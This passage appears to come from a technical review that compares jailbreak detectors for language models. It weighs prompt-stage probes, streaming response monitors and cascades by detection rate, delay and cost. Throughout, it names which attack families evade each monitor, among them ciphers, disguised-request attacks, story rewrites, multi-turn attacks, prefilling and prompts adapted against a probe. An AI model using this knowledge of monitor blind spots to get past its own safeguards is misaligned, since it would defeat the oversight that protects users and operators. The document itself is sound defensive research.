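The standard version of TrajGuard blocked only 38% of successful cipher attacks on Llama-2 and 30% on Llama-3.1, but 54% on Mistral and 67% on Vicuna. On Llama-3.1, Qwen3Guard let through slightly fewer cipher attacks than TrajGuard after reading only the prompt, so a cipher doesn't always hide the request from a text classifier.

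These shares are rough. If each rate comes from 100 attempts, TrajGuard blocked 6 of 16 successful attacks on Llama-2 and 6 of 20 on Llama-3.1. The 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 61% for Llama-2 and about 15% to 52% for Llama-3.1. On Llama-3.1, TrajGuard and Qwen3Guard differ by one attack.

The judge may explain why the Llama results appear to contradict the claim that the model's activations expose the cipher. TrajGuard stops a response only if the monitor raises an alert and the judge then agrees. With the retrained judge (last column), the system stopped between 70% and 82% of the successful cipher attacks, so the monitor must have raised an alert on at least that many. In the standard version, the judge apparently dismissed many correct alerts.

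This gives Liu and colleagues' account of ciphers more support than their main results do. The activations moved towards the malicious region in most cases, although the regions contained no cipher examples. But the monitor also reacts to many harmless answers, and there is no false positive rate for the system with the retrained judge. Testing that system also no longer measures transfer to unseen families, because its judge was retrained on both kinds of attack.

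### SafeProbing and the timing of a check

SafeProbing tests timing more cleanly because it can use the same score at different moments. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how readily the model would describe its own draft as "illegal and unethical", either once at the end or at randomly chosen points during generation. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts that led to a safe outcome. AutoDAN-Turbo uses a language model to build a library of attack strategies. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and hides it in a task such as completing a table, and DRA disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it.

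| Model | Attack | No defence | One check at the end | Checks at 5% of steps | Checks at 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7 | 28.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReNeLLM | 20.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DRA | 5.6 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ReNeLLM | 0.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
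| Mistral-7B | DRA | 15.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Against AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen, the check at the end blocked about 3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while checking 5% of the steps blocked about 91%. On Mistral, the check at the end already blocked about 85%, so the benefit of checking earlier depends heavily on the model.

One of the paper's examples shows how a late check can miss a harmful answer. In a response about identity theft, the loss was between 0.07 and 0.23 at several points where the model described methods. The threshold was 2.0, so a check at any of these points would have stopped the response. But the response ended with a paragraph on how organisations can protect people, and the loss there was 5.29 because the warning about illegal content no longer fitted the text just before it.

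Part of the gain may come from the extra chances to raise an alarm. The threshold stayed at 2.0 throughout, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues don't report false positives separately for each checking rate. A fair test would set each version's threshold so that all versions refused the same number of harmless prompts. The single check might then do better with a looser threshold.

Another of their experiments suggests that extra alarms explain only a small part of the gain. They ran SafeProbing on Qwen without fine-tuning and with a stricter threshold of 1.0. With checks during generation, 82.7% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts still led to a safe outcome, and the system refused only 10 of XSTest's harmless prompts. Even if a single check at the end had refused none of them, checking during generation would have added at most 10 refusals.

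The test compares one point in the response with another and has no prompt-only version, so it can't show that the response is a better source than the prompt. It does show that a comparison of the two could underrate the response by checking it only at the end.

SafeProbing also provides some evidence of transfer. The average share of safe outcomes across seven attack methods rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. The fine-tuning data included no examples of these attacks. It consisted mainly of 600 labelled answers from the safety dataset SafeRLHF, along with ordinary answers and refusals.

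The threshold is less clearly independent of those attacks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose 2.0 because it separated harmful from harmless samples in their plots. In the appendix's versions of those plots, the harmful samples came from AutoDAN, DRA and AutoDAN-Turbo, which are all also in the test, so they may have chosen the threshold with some knowledge of how these attacks score.

The results also vary by attack family. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, between 92% and 100% of AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and REDA prompts led to safe outcomes. For DRA, the figures were 75%, 69% and 61%. DRA conceals the request in the prompt and makes the model reconstruct it, so reading the response should be especially useful. SafeProbing stops most DRA attacks, but it is least reliable against this family.

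Ciphers were also among the hardest attacks for TrajGuard, so a disguised request doesn't become easy to detect just because the model has started to answer it. A prompt-stage probe may still miss such requests more often.

Some of SafeProbing's advantage may also come from the text of the response rather than from information found only in the activations. SelfEval, a defence that prompts the model to assess its own answer, averaged 80.1% safe outcomes on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral over the same seven attacks. A developer could get much of the benefit of waiting for the response without probing activations, especially on Mistral.

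### A corrected claim about prefilling attacks

Prefilling attacks seem to offer a simple reason to read the response, because the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In June 2026, Mitra claimed in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that prompt-stage defences miss these attacks and that a probe on the first few response tokens stops them. But in November, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including both of these findings.

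According to the note, one theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that compare an activation with a reference region typical of benign text, and intervene when

similarity(h, R) < τ

Here h is the activation at a single layer, R is the benign region and τ is a threshold. If an attack keeps the similarity at or above τ whenever the defence checks, the defence never intervenes. Mitra points out that this holds whether the defence checks once at the end of the prompt or at every generated token.

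The argument is valid, but it shows only that this kind of defence will miss an attack that stays inside the benign region. That follows directly from how the defence works, since any detector with a threshold will miss an attack whose scores never cross it. It is harder to show that real attacks can do this while still producing harmful answers. In the proof sketch, Mitra addresses this with a claim about how prefilling changes activations, but that claim rests on the unsupported experiments.

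The argument also doesn't favour the response over the prompt. Mitra presents response-time probing as its "constructive contrapositive", but the contrapositive is only that if the defence intervenes, the activation must have left the benign region. It doesn't follow that activations will leave the region when the model writes something harmful, which is an empirical claim. The drift in TrajGuard's scores supports that claim for other kinds of jailbreak, but the attacks used to test TrajGuard and SafeProbing don't include prefilling.

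It isn't clear that prompt-stage detectors are especially weak against prefilling attacks either, since a prefill can't change the score of a probe that reads only the user's request. To find out which detectors miss these attacks, researchers would have to compare a probe on the request, one at the end of the prefill, and one on the generated response.

Attackers who adapt to a particular detector can defeat it completely. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a prompt-stage probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted ones.

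## What does it cost to detect harm after the response has begun?

A generation-stage detector can't flag harm until the model has written something, and this delay has several drawbacks. The user may see harmful text before the system stops it. The detector's checks may slow the answer for every user, most of whom have asked for nothing harmful. The service uses computation on responses that it then abandons. A false alarm cuts off a harmless answer after the user has started reading it, whereas a false alarm from a prompt-stage detector blocks the answer before it starts.

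### How much text gets out?

The first drawback depends on the detection delay, the number of response tokens the model generates before the detector fires. Liu and colleagues measured TrajGuard's delay on twelve attack methods. The average was about 18 to 33 tokens for most methods, and the longest was about 86, for DeepInception.

At 50 tokens a second, generating 33 tokens takes 0.66 seconds and generating 86 takes 1.7 seconds. An English word averages roughly 1.3 tokens, so the user would receive about 25 words in the first case and 66 in the second. Few people can read 66 words in 1.7 seconds, but they can finish reading after generation stops because the text is still on the screen. If the service then deletes the text, an attacker's program may already have saved each token as it arrived.

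These delays count from the start of the response, not from the first harmful word, so the same delay can expose very different amounts of harmful text. Suppose a detector fires at token 86 in two responses. One opens with 80 tokens of scene-setting and exposes six harmful tokens, while the other lists materials from its first line and exposes all 86.

### Holding back the newest tokens

A service can keep harmful text from the user by delaying the display. Suppose it always holds back the newest B tokens and discards them if the detector fires. If the model generates v tokens a second and the detector fires at token D, then

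extra wait for the first word = B / v

tokens shown before the stop = D − B, or 0 if B is larger than D

The table shows the effect at 50 tokens a second.

| Tokens held back | Extra wait for the first word | Shown if the detector fires at token 33 | Shown if it fires at token 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 33 | 86 |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 13 | 66 |
| 40 | 0.8 s | 0 | 46 |
| 90 | 1.8 s | 0 | 0 |

The buffer makes the user wait only once, before the first word. Text then arrives at the normal speed. When the model finishes, the service can release the remaining tokens together, so the complete answer arrives no later than it would have without the buffer.

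*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for a service whose classifier reads only complete responses. The service can show text immediately and withdraw it if it proves harmful or, at the extreme, hold back every response until the classifier has read it. For a 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second, the wait would be 10 seconds.

A buffer only has to cover the gap between the first harmful token and the alarm. In the example with 80 tokens of scene-setting, holding back six tokens would keep all the harmful text from the user. To choose B, a service therefore needs to know how many tokens the detector takes to fire once the harm has begun.

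The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes close to measuring this for Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which classifies each response token as it arrives. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. In nearly 86% of the responses, the monitor first flagged a token in that sentence. A service that released text one finished sentence at a time could have hidden the whole marked sentence in those cases. At 20 words a sentence, the wait would be about half a second. The team removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the 86% figure describes the clearer cases.

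### When do a few dozen tokens matter?

Many harmful answers start harmlessly. In the TrajGuard example described earlier, the system stopped the response before any of the tutorial on manipulation appeared. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *Kelp* to find the first harmful word in each response. That word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples. When a response starts harmlessly, letting the user see the first few tokens does little harm.

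But a dangerous fact, such as the name of a chemical, a dose or a line of code, may take only five or ten tokens, and an attacker can ask for it first or request one fact at a time. Detectors that smooth their scores are poorly suited to such short answers. In the earlier worked example, TrajGuard's alert came at the sixth token after a sudden jump in the score, and a five-token answer would have ended by then. A buffer alone wouldn't help, because the detector would have no later tokens to read. The service would also need to check the complete answer before releasing it.

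Training can make this weakness worse. Li, Wu and colleagues train their detector, also called Kelp, on labels for whole responses, but they label the first ten tokens of every response as harmless, even if the response is harmful. This discourages false alarms at the start and fits most of their data, but it also teaches the detector to give low scores where a short dangerous answer would appear.

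### Actions that take effect at once

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or changing files. It writes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it. A call that deletes a folder might take 25 tokens, about as many as TrajGuard needed to catch most attacks. A service can remove text from a screen, but it can't recall an email or, without a backup, restore a deleted folder.

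When an agent calls a tool, the software has to hold the call until the detector has scored every token in it. Delaying the text that the user sees isn't enough, because the call goes to the tool. For an irreversible action, the software could also run a slower judge model or ask a person for approval. These steps lengthen the task, but only when the agent acts.

Harm that builds up over several calls is harder to stop. Suppose an agent copies customer records to a temporary folder, compresses them and uploads them to an outside server. Each of the first two calls could be part of an ordinary backup. If the detector recognises the theft only at the third call, blocking the upload still prevents the leak. But if the first call had sent an email, detection at the third call would be too late to stop it.

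The detection delays given here come from written answers, so we can't infer from them how quickly a detector would recognise a harmful tool call, which is often short and highly structured.

### Why an ordinary classifier does badly on partial answers

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to take a classifier trained on complete responses and run it after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested this with classifiers built on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The table shows the F1 score averaged over harmful and harmless responses, in percent. The last column gives the results for their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge unfinished responses.

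| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, after every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

Most of the ordinary classifier's loss came from false alarms. At 7 billion parameters, it stopped 37% of harmless responses when it ran after every token, compared with 7% when it read them whole.

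The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate language model that reads the text of the prompt and the response, not the guarded model's activations. During training, one part scores each token and another scores the complete response. An extra term in the loss pushes the two to agree:

agreement = 1 − R + R × T

R is the score for the complete response, and T is the highest score of any token. The training penalises the monitor when R is high but T is low, so a response that it scores as harmful overall should contain at least one token with a high score. If R is 0.9 and T is 0.2, agreement is 0.28 and the penalty is large. If T is 0.95 instead, agreement is 0.96 and the penalty nearly disappears. Removing this penalty lowered F1 at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

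Kelp, which reads the guarded model's activations, also needs special training. Like TRACE's detector, it is a recurrent network. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, a version with ordinary training reached an F1 of 0.84 when only the score at the last token counted, but 0.51 when any token could stop the response. With the full training method, which also penalises sudden jumps and drops in the score, F1 was 0.85 when only the last token counted and 0.83 when any token could stop the response.

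### How early do streaming monitors fire?

*AERIC* (2026) describes a fourth system, which is designed to raise an alarm shortly before harm appears. Like Kelp, it uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. The table compares when the four systems raise an alarm and how much accuracy they lose by not waiting for the complete response.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it fires | Accuracy compared with reading the complete response |
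|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Text | After 18% of a harmful response, on average | F1 0.1 and 0.3 points lower at two sizes, 4.7 higher at the third |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Text | Within the first unsafe sentence in 86% of cases | F1 1.9 to 2.8 points lower |
| Kelp | Activations | No delay reported | F1 0.4 to 2.5 points lower |
| AERIC | Activations | Within 8 tokens for 34% to 68% of harmful requests | No such comparison |

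The losses are small, but the rows aren't directly comparable. Each monitor faced different data, and the timing figures measure different things.

Even 18% of a response can be a lot of text. The harmful responses in FineHarm, the dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues built for their monitor, average about 416 words, and 18% of that is about 75 words. At 50 tokens a second, the model would write them in roughly two seconds. About half of the harmful responses triggered the monitor within the first 10% of their text, and over 80% within the first 30%.

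Some of this speed may come from the prompt. In FineHarm's 29,082 exchanges, nearly all of the harmful responses followed harmful prompts. A classifier given only whether the prompt was harmful could label 79% of the responses correctly. The monitor scored far higher, so it must also use the response, but a harmful prompt could make it more likely to flag the response from the first token. A jailbreak that disguises the request would remove that advantage.

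The gain of 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters is also less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary classifier did worse at that size than at 1.5 billion, which suggests that its training went badly. At the two smaller sizes, the Streaming Content Monitor nearly matched a check of the complete response.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version learns to flag a response once harm has appeared, rather than when it seems likely, because of how its training data was labelled. For each unsafe response, the developers cut the text off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that point became a candidate for the start of the harm. A judge model then read only the text up to that point and had to agree that it was already unsafe. This second check matters because some models will continue almost any opening with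 harmful text.

### Can a monitor fire before the harm appears?

AERIC takes the opposite approach. Its first score predicts whether harmful text is about to begin. If the harm in a training response starts at token o, the label at token t is

label = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

H sets how many tokens ahead the monitor should predict harm. With H = 10 and harm starting at token 40, tokens 30 to 40 get the label 1. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly could stop the response ten tokens before the harm.

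This score alone reacts too readily to emotional or sensitive conversations, so AERIC adds two others. One measures signs of a safe, supportive answer, and the other measures whether the activations have moved in an unsafe direction since the prompt. The monitor combines them as

score = hazard − α × support + β × drift

and smooths the result with a running average. The weights α and β set how much the second and third scores count. On a dataset of harmful advice, adding the support score raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, and adding drift raised it to 0.86. These figures use the score at the end of the response, so they don't measure early detection.

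*AERIC* reports how many harmful requests the monitor flagged within the first 64 tokens of the answer. The table shows these results as percentages, along with those for Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

| Requests | Model | AERIC, by token 8 | AERIC, by token 64 | Qwen3Guard, by token 8 | Qwen3Guard, by token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 64.4 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-4-E4B | 34.4 | 46.6 | 4.4 | 32.8 |
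| SocialHarmBench | Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| SocialHarmBench | Gemma-4-E4B | 67.6 | 73.6 | 6.0 | 29.6 |

On HarmBench with Qwen3-8B, AERIC raised 89% of its flags within the first eight tokens of the response. Few harmful answers contain anything harmful that early, if Kelp's data are typical. AERIC may be predicting what comes next, but it may also be recognising the request, because it uses a summary of the prompt's activations. The requests were plainly harmful and used no jailbreak, so a probe on the prompt might have caught many of them before the response began.

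The test also counts flags over all requests, whether the model complied or refused. If the model refused most of them, Qwen3Guard was right not to flag those responses, and many of AERIC's flags interrupted refusals. AERIC's threshold allowed it to flag up to 10% of harmless examples in separate calibration data, while Qwen3Guard used its built-in decision. The results show that AERIC flags responses early, but not that it predicts harm or would catch a jailbreak early.

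### What does every user pay?

Liu and colleagues report that TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna-7B. If the model otherwise generated 50 tokens a second, this delay would lower its speed to about 40, and a 500-token answer would take 12.6 seconds instead of 10.

In another test, with answers limited to 128 tokens, TrajGuard added an average of 189.9 milliseconds per answer. Running the judge every 40 tokens, without the activation monitor, added 750.2 milliseconds. TrajGuard's average is hard to reconcile with the first test's 5.2 milliseconds per token, which would add 666 milliseconds to a 128-token answer. The two figures are consistent only if the answers averaged about 37 tokens.

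In the second test, the activation monitor alone added only 0.8 milliseconds per answer, so the judge accounts for nearly all of the delay. At the calling rates given earlier, at least 94% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions and 53% of XSTest's questions never reached the judge. The delay therefore fell on a minority of answers, which must have paused for at least 0.4 seconds on average to produce the overall figure.

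Monitors that reuse the language model's activations add much less delay than separate guard models. Kelp added about 0.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-8B, which raised the time to generate a 1,024-token answer from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. AERIC increased the time for answers of up to 64 tokens by 2.3% on the same model, while Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter streaming version increased it by 79%. WildGuard, an ordinary guard model that read the unfinished answer every eight tokens, more than tripled it.

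Those comparisons used a single graphics processor. A service could run the guard model on separate hardware while the main model writes, which would reduce the delay but not the computation. The small percentages for Kelp and AERIC could also grow on faster serving software, because a fixed delay per token would be a larger share of a shorter generation time.

### Responses that the service abandons

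Stopping attacks partway through wastes very little computation. In the earlier example, a service has a million conversations, 100 of them attacks. If a full answer has 500 tokens and every attack runs to token 86 before the system stops it, the service wastes 8,600 tokens out of about 500 million. Without a detector, the same attacks would have produced up to 50,000 tokens.

False alarms waste more tokens. If the roughly 20,000 harmless answers interrupted in that example each stop halfway, they waste 5 million tokens, or 1% of the total, not counting any attempt to answer again. An attacker who floods the service with requests could change this balance, and a prompt-stage detector would save more by blocking those requests before generation begins.

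### Harmless answers cut off midway

False alarms add up when any token can stop a response, as the earlier calculation showed. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this effect with Kelp on FineHarm. With one verdict at the end of each response, Kelp caught 98.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. Letting any token stop the response raised detection only to 99.1%, while false alarms rose to 3.6%.

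Waiting for more evidence reduces mistaken stops. The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be consecutive. Raising k increased the share of correct stops from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. A higher k also lets more text through before the stop. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a low k for services used by children and a higher one for customer support, where interruptions do more damage.

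When a detector raises an alarm, the service can end the conversation, but it can also generate a new answer, switch to another model, ask the user to clarify the request or refer the case to a person. TrajGuard pauses the response while a judge checks the alarm. If the judge rejects the alarm, the user still gets the answer after the pause. Pausing also keeps more harmful text from reaching the user during the check, although it can't undo what the user has already seen.

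### Does hidden reasoning make waiting cheaper?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services hide this reasoning from the user. In those services, a detector could read hundreds of response tokens before the user sees any text. If a model reasons for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, the user already waits 10 seconds. If the detector fires during that time, the service can stop the response before the user sees any of it. The detector adds no delay if it keeps up with the model.

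Detectors can find harm in reasoning text, at least when they read it as text. On a benchmark of reasoning traces in the Qwen3Guard report, the best earlier guard model had an F1 of 81.1. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter streaming version scored 85.4, compared with 84.0 for the version that reads the complete text. At the other two sizes, the streaming version scored 0.4 and 2.0 points lower than the complete-text version.

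These scores don't measure how often the alarm would come before the first visible word, which determines the saving. The report also applies its timing test to 569 samples that include reasoning, counting from the first unsafe sentence in either the reasoning or the answer. A service that hides the reasoning also needs to know how often that sentence falls in the reasoning, because some models may reason briefly and harmlessly and then write a harmful answer.

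The probes in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* suggest that activations may also give an early signal here. But those probes predicted compliance rather than harm, and much of their signal came from the prompt.

Reasoning may also cause more false alarms. When a model is asked about poison, its reasoning may describe the danger in detail before it refuses or gives a safe answer. A detector that fires on the description would block that harmless response. Hiding the reasoning saves no computation, since the service still has to generate it.

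The benefit could be greatest for agents, because a detector that finds a harmful plan in the reasoning can stop the model before it writes the tool call. But the plan may not appear in the reasoning, so the software would still need to check the call.

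## When should a system read the prompt, the response or both?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published accounts of detectors they built for their own commercial models. Google DeepMind's probes read only the prompt. Anthropic first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, but attackers found ways past them, so it replaced them with a system that reads the two together.

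### Cheap classifiers that read only the prompt

Anthropic's first system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two language models as classifiers, one to read the text of the prompt and the other to read the response as it streamed. Such classifiers are expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

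One study tested whether classifiers that reuse the guarded model's activations could detect jailbreaks with less computation. All of these classifiers read only the prompt. A prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation, and prompts contain most of the tokens a service handles.

The team compared three linear probes. The mean probe and the moving-average probe are trained the same way, and they pool the prompt's tokens as the linear Gemini probes described earlier do. The suffix probe adds a question about biological weapons after the conversation and reads the last token of that question. As a fourth option, the team retrained only the guarded model's last layer as a classifier.

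These classifiers were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The table compares each method with separate classifiers of different sizes. It lists the computation each requires as a percentage of the guarded model's, and most of these percentages are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

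| Method | Extra computation | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to one costing 25% |

Pooling alone explains the gap between the first two probes. The suffix probe's result fits the later finding in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) that adding a classification question consistently improved a probe's detection of malicious prompts on benchmarks left out of training. Even a question that named no criterion helped the probe rank prompts, and naming the real criterion helped further at low false positive rates.

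The red-team prompts are a limited test of the probes. The team kept only prompts whose responses the original output classifier flagged as harmful, so the test omits attacks that this classifier missed. The red-teamers were also attacking other models and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the probes might do worse against people who target them directly.

### Why judge a response together with its prompt?

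The fragmented requests and "food flavorings" answers described earlier exposed the weakness of using separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. Each classifier reads only one of them and lacks the context the other would provide.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate prompt and response classifiers with one exchange classifier, a language model that reads the text of both. It first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes, with the prompt still in its context. It caches its work on the prompt, so each batch adds little computation. The team used their existing prompt classifier as the exchange classifier, without training it specially for the task.

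To compare the systems, the team offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to find one strategy for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was about half as high, but the counts are small. If the true rates were equal and the discoveries were independent, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time.

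The exchange classifier also used a larger language model to read responses than the old output classifier did, and it guarded a different Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger classifier rather than from reading both sides. Red-teamers also needed more time to break the exchange classifier. With the separate classifiers, they found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. With the exchange classifier, they found one, and it took 100 hours.

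### Let a cheap detector decide what to check

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. A cascade reduces that cost by running a cheap detector on everything and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The cost per exchange is

total cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

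Anthropic's first cascade used two language models. The first was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The later production system replaced the first model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated 5.5% of traffic, for an average of about 0.055 units. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as the paper reports.

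The production probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model as it processes the prompt and generates the response. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, an exchange classifier reads the text, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe's score is 2, the classifier's is −4, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above 0. The weighted scores add up to 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the response continues. A low classifier score can outweigh a doubtful alarm from the probe, but the probe's score still affects the total.

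Combining the probe with a text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. That pair let fewer attacks through than the two text classifiers did together. But red-teamers wrote these attacks against earlier systems, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

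### What do the headline figures compare?

Two versions of the paper's abstract give figures for different systems. The version that Cunningham and colleagues posted on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. The proceedings version reports a 40-fold reduction and a rate of 0.05% for the production system with the probe. The table shows all four systems, with computation relative to the separate classifiers.

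| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Both reductions in compute are measured against the single exchange classifier, the system that uses the most. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reductions are about 3.6-fold and 29-fold. The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold figure, because updating the larger classifier cut compute threefold on its own.

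The reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same work, describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is relative to the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. The drop is about 32% relative to the 0.073% for the paper's own version of the separate classifiers, and the production system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. The post's estimate of 1% extra computation uses another baseline, the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

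The production system has the best red-team record, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate its rate precisely. If its true rate equalled that of the separate classifiers, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. In over 1,700 hours, no red-teamer found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in enough detail. Paid red-teamers found no such attack on the cascade without a probe either, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

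Anthropic also claims in its post that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The red-team results don't test this claim, because they measure the whole system. The adapted prompts described earlier got past a different prompt-stage probe in all 300 attempts.

### Which inputs broke the Gemini probes?

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on known jailbreaks, harmful requests rewritten as stories, and prompts of about 900,000 tokens, none of which appeared in the training data.

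The table shows the percentage of attacks missed by the simplest probe, the sliding-window attention probe described earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. The team selected the sliding-window probe for further tests.

| Type of attack | Linear probe, mean | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
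| Conversations that become harmful over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Better pooling largely fixed the failure on very long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Better pooling helped less with conversations and almost not at all with stories. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

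Flash missed about half as many of these attacks as the probe, which is a good reason to add a second stage. In the team's cascade, a prompt with a low probe score passes, one with a high score triggers the safeguard, and Flash classifies those in between. A version that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

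Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues suggest probing responses in future work. Their results so far support probing prompts as a first check that takes little compute, but don't show how many of the missed stories a probe could detect once Gemini began to answer.

In both Anthropic's and Google's cascades, the stronger classifier never checks an attack if the probe gives it a low score. Unlike a prompt-only probe, Anthropic's probe can still flag the attack at each new response token.

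### What can two detectors catch together?

Another arrangement lets either detector block an exchange. Suppose a prompt-stage probe catches 72% of attacks, the rate for Doda's final-token probe on wrapped requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and a generation-stage detector catches 90% of the attacks the probe misses, a figure invented for this example. Out of 1,000 attacks, the probe catches 720 and the second detector catches 252 of the remaining 280, so together they catch 97.2%.

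In general, if p is the first detector's rate and q is the second's rate on attacks that the first missed,

combined rate = p + (1 − p) × q

The value q is the second detector's detection rate on the attacks that the first missed. A common mistake is to use its rate on all attacks instead. The two rates are equal only if the second detector does as well on the missed attacks as on the rest, and an attack that hides its request well can be hard for both detectors. For example, ciphers remained difficult for TrajGuard after the model had started to answer.

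| Second detector's rate on the 280 missed attacks | Extra attacks caught | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 252 | 97.2% |
| 64% | 180 | 90.0% |
| 50% | 140 | 86.0% |
| 20% | 56 | 77.6% |

The 64% row is the worst case for a second detector that catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. All 100 attacks it misses are then among the 280 that the probe missed, so adding the probe catches no more attacks. The lower rows apply if the second detector is weaker overall, or if attackers learn which attacks get past the probe and concentrate on those.

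To find q, a developer has to run the second detector on the first one's misses and count only the misses that produced harmful answers. None of the studies described here gives a reliable figure for a prompt-stage probe followed by a generation-stage one. Mitra tested this pairing, but the correction described earlier also applies to those results.

False positives add up in the same way. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and their errors are independent, the pair flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. In a million harmless conversations, that is 19,900 interruptions instead of the 10,000 from one detector. To bring the total back to 1%, the service would have to set each detector's false positive rate to about 0.5%, and both would then catch fewer attacks.

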